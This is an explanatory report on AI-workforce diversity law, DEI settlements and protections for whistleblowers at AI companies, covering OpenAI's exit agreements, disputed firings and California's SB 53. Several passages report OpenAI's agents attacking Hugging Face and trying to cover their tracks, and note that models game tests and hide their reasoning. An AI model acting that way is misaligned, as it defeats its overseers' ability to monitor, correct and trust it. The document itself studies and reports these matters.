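| Company | Month | Payment under the False Claims Act | Among the allegations |
|---|---|---:|---|
| IBM | April | $17.1 million | Bonuses linked to demographic targets; "diverse" interview lists |
| Deloitte | August | $21.5 million | Lists of promotion candidates by race and sex; restricted career programmes |
| Accenture | September | $25 million | Unpublished workforce goals, which one employee called "stealth" goals |
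| Lockheed Martin | November | $22 million | Changes to pay awards because of employees' race |

The allegations vary in seriousness. Legal 500's *Lockheed Martin’s $29.5 Million Settlement Reinforces DOJ’s Growing Scrutiny* (2026) reports a claim that personnel staff pressed managers to remove white employees from a list for extra pay rises and add minority employees. If true, this would be a clear case of racial discrimination. An interview list that merely includes more candidates is much easier to defend. No court ruled on the allegations, so the settlements do not show which practices a court would find unlawful. The U.S. Department of Justice's *IBM Pays $17 Million to Resolve Allegations of Discrimination* states that there was no finding of liability, and Mondaq's *DOJ Continues DEI False Claims Act Enforcement With $25 Million Accenture Settlement* reports that Accenture denied the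 conduct. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) adds that the US government had previously endorsed the kind of policies it now penalises.

According to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Civil Rights Fraud Initiative Claims Another DEI-Related FCA Settlement*, the Deloitte case began when a whistleblower, a former employee, gave information to the American Alliance for Equal Rights, which campaigns against racial preferences. The group sued and will receive $4.3 million. It must also tell Deloitte, in confidence, who the former employee was, which may worry other insiders who want to remain anonymous.

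Whistleblower law can therefore be used against some versions of the proposal to diversify the AI workforce. That proposal is still compatible with protecting whistleblowers. A worker who sees an employer reject an applicant because of race should be able to report it safely, whatever the applicant's race. But employers may abandon lawful outreach too, because even a weak claim is expensive to fight.

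None of the four companies is a leading developer of AI models, but the initiative may have reached Google, which is. Medlin and Bell (2026) write in *DOJ Is Ramping Up FCA Investigations of DEI Practices* that the company reportedly received a demand for information about its diversity practices. Reuters could not immediately verify the original report (Carrier Management, 2025).

### What companies and funders have changed

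Some AI companies had begun cutting back their diversity programmes before the Justice Department announced its initiative. In January 2025 Meta told staff it would stop requiring diverse lists of candidates and disband its diversity team. It said it would replace equity training with programmes on fair and consistent practices for everyone. In February Google dropped its targets for hiring people from under-represented groups but kept its employee groups. OpenAI replaced a web page about its commitment to diversity with one called "Building dynamic teams". IBM later ended or changed some of the programmes the government had investigated, while denying that they were unlawful, according to HR Brew's *IBM agrees to pay $17 million to settle first False Claims Act* (2026).

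In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation, a major funder of university computing research, began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including many concerned with diversity. It continued to support wider participation in science, but said this work must create opportunities for all Americans and not favour some groups over others.

Some of these changes matter more than others. Dropping a hiring target may have little effect if the company still advertises widely and interviews fairly, but cancelling a grant can close a training programme.

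### A different rule in Britain

Britain allows employers slightly more freedom. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer choosing between two equally qualified people may pick the one from an under-represented group, if this is a proportionate way to address the imbalance. The employer cannot have a policy of always doing so, or choose a weaker candidate. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that Cheshire Police had misused this rule by treating 127 applicants as equally qualified because they had all passed the same stage. As a result, the force had rejected Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man.

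Two researchers are seldom exactly equal, so the rule would probably decide few appointments at an AI laboratory. British law may make more difference to training, because it gives employers more room to run schemes for under-represented groups. Sweden and Finland have gone further, combining gender quotas with funding for women's start-ups and special programmes. Vargas-Solar reports relative success there, but because the measures were used together, it is unclear how much the quotas contributed.

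### The objection from merit

Critics argue that employers should hire the best researchers and that considering race or sex makes this harder. The March 2026 order makes this argument in economic terms, claiming that diversity programmes raise staff turnover, harm collaboration and reduce the pool of available workers, but it cites no evidence. Wallrich and colleagues found that diversity has almost no average effect on team performance, which gives little support to the claim about collaboration, although they studied mixed teams and not hiring preferences.

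The objection is strongest against preferences. An employer who rejects the better candidate because of race or sex wrongs that person, even if the team performs just as well. Preferences can also lead colleagues to doubt people who would have got the job anyway.

The objection based on merit is much weaker against wider recruitment. If a laboratory doubles its number of applicants, and the new ones are as able on average and vary as much, there is a 50% chance that the best applicant is one of them. Wider recruitment also addresses the worry about a smaller pool of workers. Existing standards may also measure merit badly. Carnegie Mellon's old admissions rule favoured students who had already learned to program, but the university found that students admitted without that preference did just as well.

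Some advocates reply that merit depends on what a team lacks. This is a good reason for hiring people with the missing skills, but not for using race or sex as a substitute for those skills. West and colleagues' proposal to reward executives for hiring more people from under-represented groups is harder to defend on grounds of merit, because it could give managers a reason to pass over the better candidate.

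## What keeps AI workers from reporting concerns?

Workers who notice a danger inside an AI company may have good reasons to keep quiet, because they could lose money, their job or their visa by reporting it, and the report might not lead to any action. Most documented cases since 2024 involve OpenAI. That may be due as much to how many of its former staff have spoken publicly as to how the company treats them, so the cases are a poor guide to which employer is worst.

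### Contracts and equity

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. He wrote that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). OpenAI's exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, which he refused to sign even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity. *OpenAI Exodus* puts that at 85% of his family's net worth.

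Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, had seen the agreement. In her account, which Futurism quotes, it forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to an account in *Recent OpenAI departures*, people had 60 days to sign. OpenAI could also bar former employees from the annual sales where they could sell their equity for cash, so even those who signed had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

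Because of the secrecy, people considering a job at OpenAI could not learn about these terms from former employees. William Saunders, who resigned from an OpenAI safety team in February 2024, answered "no comment" when someone asked why. In June, after OpenAI had dropped the agreements, he signed an open letter about the risks of advanced AI, and in September he testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Given the timing, the agreements may have kept him quiet, but he may have had other reasons for waiting.

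OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he accepted that the exit papers had mentioned cancelling equity but said he had not known about it. Vox then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but someone at the company had chosen to include that power.

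In May 2024 OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from existing terms unless they were mutual, according to a statement in Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). The threat of losing equity could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's, because those who complied gave the company no reason to do so. The reversal ended that threat for most of them, but former employees, including Kokotajlo, still had to keep confidential information secret.

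Meta has gone further and enforced such a contract. Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly Facebook's director of public policy, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in 2025. Meta called it false and defamatory and used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes her on stage in London months later, miming sealed lips and gesturing to her fellow speaker whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook. She was not an AI researcher, but her case gives researchers at Meta a reason to take their own contracts seriously.

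### What insiders asked for in 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

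The Verge Today summarises the four commitments they wanted. In the letter's fuller wording, a company would promise:

- not to ban criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding equity that the worker has already earned;
- to give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
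- not to retaliate against workers who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline. The fourth commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because a worker would decide when the other routes had failed. Transformer notes that executives fear staff would be free to release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. To limit this risk, the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed.

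The next month, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements were illegal. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that they asked for an immediate investigation. Their complaint covered severance and non-disclosure agreements, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). They alleged that OpenAI required staff to give up government whistleblower payments and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

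OpenAI said that it had never tried to stop anyone from talking to regulators, and it published its whistleblowing policy that October. The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding. Even if OpenAI did not intend to silence anyone, a broad agreement that does not mention regulators can deter employees from reporting concerns to them. Few employees would know that a court might refuse to enforce it. Asking a lawyer costs money and may feel like a first step towards a dispute.

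### Dismissals with disputed reasons

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation into leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that it was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and that managers had reprimanded him for it. He said the alleged leak was a document on preparing for advanced AI that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him it had fired him rather than warned him because of the memo. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

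Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* reports that the company accuses her of sex discrimination against a male employee. She told the Wall Street Journal that this was "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what the male employee alleged and how OpenAI investigated it.

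OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. All three had worked on keeping advanced models "monitorable", meaning that people can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Korbak and Balesni had also worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to examine the incident.

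On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones, they found disappearing Signal messages exchanged with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later, OpenAI fired all three researchers at the same hour.

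| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal and reported opening the email by accident |

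Korbak believes he was really fired for his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models, according to a post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source for The Information. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree to limits on unmonitorable designs. Greenblatt also denies leaking to the reporters.

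OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement that the breach went beyond what the three had described, and that OpenAI has never fired anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI also had reason to worry about espionage, since the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, 2026).

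Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni spoke to outsiders and that OpenAI had authorised at least some of this contact. They disagree about whether the permission covered how the pair communicated and what they shared.

### What would a court need to know?

A court would first ask whether the workers had made a protected disclosure. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who said that California protects reports to the government or within the company, but not to private outsiders or the press. He added that reports to outside safety groups probably should not have legal protection. By Bullock's account, Korbak's messages to METR would not count as protected disclosures, whatever they contained.

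The researchers' internal warnings are a more promising basis for a claim. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) explains that the state's main whistleblower law covers reports of legal violations. A model whose reasoning is hard to read does not obviously break any law, so a claim could fail before the court considered why OpenAI fired the researchers.

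If the court did reach that question, California law would require the worker to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The employer would then have to show, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have fired the worker anyway for a legitimate reason. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this test in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson had reported that his manager told him to spoil slow-selling paint so that the company would not have to buy it back from a shop. The company said it had fired him for poor performance.

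Under this test, an employer does not automatically win by proving that the worker broke a rule. If OpenAI usually gives people a warning for using an unapproved app, a breach of that rule would not explain why it fired someone who had also made a protected report. These kinds of evidence would help a court decide:

| Evidence | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Dates in the investigation file | Whether managers suspected a breach before they knew about the worker's report |
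| The messages and documents shared | Whether they contained secrets, and whether anyone had approved sharing them |
| The policy in force at the time | Whether staff could have known that the conduct was forbidden |
| Other employees' cases | Whether people who broke the same rule without raising concerns kept their jobs |
| Managers' private messages | Whether they discussed the worker's criticism when deciding what to do |

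The public record on the October dismissals is incomplete. OpenAI had an ordinary reason to investigate, since someone had leaked. But Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing its rules for the METR investigation as the work went on, and that it never put its reasons in writing. An OpenAI spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved app but that its use was not the sole reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, which makes the reason Wang says she was given harder to understand. Security staff also questioned other employees, and what happened to them could be the most useful comparison. The disappearing messages may have removed evidence that would have helped either side.

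None of the three appears to have sued. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but the opening of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the Hugging Face attack and the company's safeguards, not the dismissals. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on October 29, but their letter cannot compel an answer as a court can. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns.

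### Dangers that break no rule

Many concerns about AI do not fit the usual idea of wrongdoing. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a launch date, despite employees' objections. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. If the employees were right, the company had undermined a voluntary pledge it made to the White House a year earlier. An employee could reasonably have wondered which agency, if any, would act on a report of a broken pledge.

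The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* argues that this uncertainty about legal protection itself discourages reports. Rewording a concern to fit an existing law may help, but some concerns are hard to reword. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that public health laws might cover some catastrophic risks but would less clearly cover dangers such as AI that is too good at persuading people.

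Company policies can be broader than the law. Four AI companies told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades their safety practices, that their policies explicitly protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, according to its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). This helps workers who are unsure of the facts, but it may not help those who know the facts but not how dangerous they are.

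In November 2026 Axios described this kind of concern on a much larger scale, after speaking to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It reported that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two of their worries, that training can teach models to game their tests and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, one researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

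Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Two dozen sources cannot show how many of several thousand employees share their views, and people with strong fears are more likely to talk to a journalist. Still, the sources described dangers to a reporter who would not name them, which suggests that fear of exposure keeps some people from reporting officially. Others may see no official body that could use a prediction about future models.

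### A small field, loyalty and distrust

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a researcher who leaves one has few comparable employers to choose from. The field of safety research is even smaller. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, a company that tests models. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Apollo and METR as two of its four embedded assessors, outside groups that examine its safety work from within. An organisation that relies on OpenAI for access might hesitate to hire someone OpenAI accuses of mishandling secrets.

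Conflict with an AI company has not always ended a person's career. METR hired Greenblatt even though, by Balesni's account, OpenAI's investigators had named him as the suspected leaker. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment firm, and Kokotajlo founded a research nonprofit. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff have real influence because companies fear losing scarce talent. This argument is more convincing for well-known researchers, or for many employees acting together, than for one junior engineer who is unknown outside the company.

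Many people also join these companies because they believe in the companies' goals. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's mission "has been central to our lives". Someone who feels that way may worry that a public scandal would help a less careful competitor, or that resigning would leave the company with one fewer cautious employee. But loyalty can also be a reason to speak. The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's own safety bodies and urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission. Loyal employees may be willing to report concerns internally but much less willing to report them outside the company.

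Much then depends on how managers respond. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI has since built new monitors, which it said flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. The warning was apparently well founded, and colleagues who saw it fail may doubt that another would succeed.

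Workers also have reasons to distrust the people who receive reports. Transformer points out that OpenAI's internal channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute. The new assessors are not a confidential alternative. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to meet more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Reporting to the government may not seem safer to workers whose employer also sells to it.

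Nobody has reliably measured how common each of these fears is. *Call on AI Companies* draws on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting channels. The Whistleblowing International Network refers to anonymous surveys in which employees said they feared retaliation. Both accounts come from organisations that campaign for stronger protection, and people who agree to be interviewed may be unusually worried.

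The AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, has designed a larger survey covering staff at six companies. The survey must keep respondents anonymous while confirming that they work there, so AIWI plans to include questions that only an insider could answer. Some of the companies may not welcome such work. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that one AI company had sent AIWI a legal demand to stop after the group campaigned for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems.

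### Who can least afford to speak?

A senior researcher with savings and a permanent right to stay in the country risks less by reporting a concern than a recent graduate with neither. The difference matters in AI because many researchers come from abroad, including more than half of recent AI software doctoral graduates in the United States. Foreign graduates who stay usually need a work visa.

The H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, is tied to a particular employer. A holder who loses the job generally has up to 60 days to find another employer willing to file a petition, change to a different status or leave the country. Someone waiting for permanent residence may also have to restart part of the process with the new employer. Britain's main skilled work visa similarly ties workers to an employer. Besides losing income, as a citizen would, a visa holder who loses a job may have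 to take children out of school and a partner away from work.

Legal protection helps workers on visas less when they have little time to stay in the country after losing a job. A court may rule for the worker years after the family has left. Workers already know the visa rules, so the employer does not need to threaten them. People who stay silent for this reason rarely tell anyone, so there is no good estimate of how many concerns go unreported in AI companies because of visas.

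Women and members of minorities may also face more retaliation when they report. In a survey of employees at a US military base, published in 2008, Michael Rehg and colleagues found that women who had reported wrongdoing experienced more retaliation than men who had. In a 2015 review of Britain's National Health Service, led by the barrister Robert Francis, among staff who had raised a concern, about 21% of those from ethnic minorities said that managers had victimised them, compared with about 13% of white staff. Both studies relied on workers' own accounts of how they were treated. Neither covered technology companies, so the size of any gap in AI is unknown.

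In a study of American financial advisers, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that after misconduct, women were 20% more likely than men to lose their jobs and 30% less likely to find new ones. Differences in productivity or in the kind of misconduct did not explain the gaps. The advisers were not whistleblowers. But if AI companies also punish women more severely for the same breach, a woman who raises a concern has more to fear from an investigation into her conduct than a man does, even if managers do not intend to retaliate.

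Timnit Gebru's disputed departure from Google in 2020, after she criticised its treatment of women, involved several of these problems. One case cannot show that Google would have treated a white man differently, but other people from under-represented groups may believe it and keep quiet.

If reporting a concern is riskier for some workers than for others, that can cancel the benefit of recruiting for different viewpoints. In the example of the medical chatbot with a fault that 10% of men and 60% of women would recognise, replacing one of five male testers with a woman raised the chance of catching it from 41% to 74%. But the company benefits only if she speaks up. If the men always report the fault and she reports it only half the times she recognises it, the chance that the company hears about it is 54%. If she reports it one time in six, the chance is 41%, the same as with five men.

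Recruiting a wider range of people may also make it safer to raise concerns. In the study of financial advisers, the gap in punishment between men and women was smaller at firms with more women among managers and executives, and minority men showed a similar pattern. An AI company might therefore hear more concerns from the rest of its staff if it promotes a wider range of people instead of only hiring them into junior jobs.

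## Which laws already protect AI workers who report?

Workers deciding whether to report a danger need to know in advance whether the law would protect them. In the United States, that depends on which state they work in, which company employs them and even how they word the concern. Four questions help to make sense of any whistleblower law:

- *Whom does it protect?* A law for employees may leave out contractors, who do much of the testing of AI models.
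- *What may they report?* Some laws cover only broken rules, while others also cover dangers.
- *To whom may they report it?* A law may protect a message to a manager or regulator but not one to an outside safety group.
- *What can they get if the employer retaliates?* A court might restore the job, award lost pay or do very little.

A worker whose report fails on any of the first three has no claim, however generous the remedy.

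### General rules in the United States

US employers can usually dismiss staff for any reason that the law does not forbid, so a worker who raises a concern needs a law that fits it. These are the likeliest to help someone in AI:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of law | A government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate | Damages, court orders, legal fees; penalty of up to $10,000 |
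| New York Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, and many individual contractors | Suspected violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body, usually after trying to alert the employer | Job back, lost pay, legal fees; penalty of up to $10,000 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Staff of listed companies and of their contractors | Suspected fraud or breaches of securities rules | A manager, a federal agency or Congress | Job back, lost pay with interest, other losses |
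| Federal contractor law | Staff of most companies with federal contracts or grants | Misconduct connected with the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A manager, contract official, inspector general or Congress | Job back, lost pay, other losses |

California's law matters most because most of the leading US AI companies have their headquarters there. It protects workers even when reporting problems is part of their job, which helps safety researchers. Workers need only reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law, so they are still protected if they make an honest mistake.

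Section 1102.5 does not protect reports of dangers that involve no violation of law. The employment firm BAM Law writes in *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* that the section also protects reports of threats to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reads it as covering only violations of law, an interpretation that fits the wording better. Under that reading, a researcher who warns that a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus is protected by section 1102.5 only if the company's conduct would break some law.

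New York's law covers that warning. It also has no minimum number of victims, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. But employment law generally depends on where someone works, so New York's law rarely helps an engineer in San Francisco.

Congress has passed whistleblower laws industry by industry, but has not passed one for AI. Railway workers, for example, are protected when they report a hazardous condition, even if it breaks no rule. AI workers can use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act only if the safety problem is also a fraud, such as a company telling investors that a model had passed tests it had failed.

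The contractor law may be a better fit, because AI companies sell to the government. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). A parallel law for defence contractors also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers. It is uncertain whether either law would protect a worker who warns about a product unrelated to the contract.

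### SB 53's two groups of employees

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) partly closed the gap in California in January 2026. It gives two levels of protection to employees of frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

All employees may report violations of SB 53 itself, because section 1102.5 already protects reports of broken laws. This covers more conduct than before, since SB 53 turned several voluntary practices into legal duties. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Frontier developers of any size must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency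 Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In 2024, OpenAI employees alleged that the company had rushed its safety tests, which would have broken only a voluntary pledge. If a large developer's published framework now promises such tests, skipping them breaks the law, and any employee may report it. However, companies write their own frameworks, and few actions would clearly violate a vague promise.

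The second group, covered employees, may also report a catastrophic risk even if no law has been broken. They are the employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The act defines these incidents to include the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft causes a loss of property. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading would therefore cover anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only a few members of the safety team. A court may have to decide, and until then an engineer outside the safety team cannot be sure which group they belong to.

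Contractors belong to neither group, although AI companies often hire them to find faults in models by attacking them. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but they would have to risk reporting before the court decided. Outside evaluators such as METR are also unprotected. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, warn that a company can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from telling a regulator about a warning the company ignored.

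### What counts as a catastrophic risk?

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

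- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many serious dangers. A fault that would kill exactly 50 people is too small to qualify. A fault that would kill 20 people in each of ten hospitals, in different months, is also too small unless a court treats all the deaths as a single incident. A cyberattack that a person directs does not qualify under the second condition, no matter how much damage it does.

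The act also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that lawful activity can still be deadly, as nuclear tests in Nevada were. This exception could become important if the armed forces rely more on AI.

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion. The San Francisco Public Press reads this exclusion as a limit on what a whistleblower can sue for. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists it among the exceptions to the definition of catastrophic risk, and this reading is more natural.

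Covered employees may report a *risk* without waiting for harm, so the San Francisco Public Press also makes the law look narrower than it is when it states that the law protects most warnings only after someone has been hurt. Most types of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but the definition of that term mainly determines which employees are covered and what companies must report. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, told the newspaper he thought the law protected people both before and after harm occurred, and the law's text supports that reading.

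Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires only reasonable cause, not proof, but researchers cannot reliably tell whether a new kind of failure would injure 30 people or 300. A cautious researcher may stay silent rather than rely on a judge to agree with their estimate.

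The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how an employee's right to warn can differ from a company's duty to report. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside California's disclosure rules. The closest category in those rules is probably a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and KJZZ reports that the agents tried to cover their tracks. But that category also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

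An employee who had warned of such an attack would not have needed to show that an incident had occurred. The act covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing it, and its list includes unsupervised cyberattacks. The hard part would have been linking the warning to $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties.

### Where can they report, and what can they win?

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem, and they may go to any of these first. "Attorney General" almost certainly means California's, since the act directs employees to the state attorney general's hotline, though Luskin finds the term unclear. It is less clear whether Congress is a "federal authority", so someone who warned a Senate committee about a danger that broke no law,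 as former OpenAI researcher William Saunders did in 2024, could not be sure of protection.

The act does not protect disclosures to journalists or independent safety groups, even in an emergency. It forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and it requires companies to tell these employees about their rights. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could therefore no longer keep a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but it could still stop them from publishing criticism.

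Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share each report and the response to it with officers and directors at least quarterly, except those the report accuses, which makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning.

Companies may still try to work out who made an anonymous report, which is easy if only a few people knew about the problem. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but must have reasonable cause for that belief to sue over retaliation. According to the Institute for Law & AI, someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the act if the company punished them.

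SB 53 uses the same burden of proof as California's general whistleblower law. Once the worker has linked the punishment to the report, the company bears the heavier burden. A judge can issue a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other employees, and an appeal does not suspend it. Such an order could be crucial for someone whose visa depends on the job, but only if it comes in time and restores the job.

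California can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation. A company with just enough revenue to count as a large developer takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes. A large developer that breaks SB 53's transparency rules faces a much larger penalty, up to $1 million per violation.

A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat to the company, but experts disagree about what the employee could win. The Institute for Law & AI expects damages to be available. Luskin objects that SB 53 mentions legal fees and court orders but not lost pay or other damages, so companies could contest them. Luskin adds that California courts already allow lawsuits over firings that violate public policy, which could provide a way to recover them. The act does not stop companies from sending disputes to private arbitration, where the public may never learn the outcome.

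Section 1102.5 forbids a company from punishing an employee because a relative reported a violation, but SB 53 has no equivalent for reports of catastrophic risk. In the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI, this gap may discourage some people from reporting.

Even a fully protected report may not lead to action. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by AIWI, Koch's nonprofit, in which none of the AI company employees who answered was confident that the government would understand and act on their concerns. The unanimous result suggests a small sample, but the doubt is reasonable. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law.

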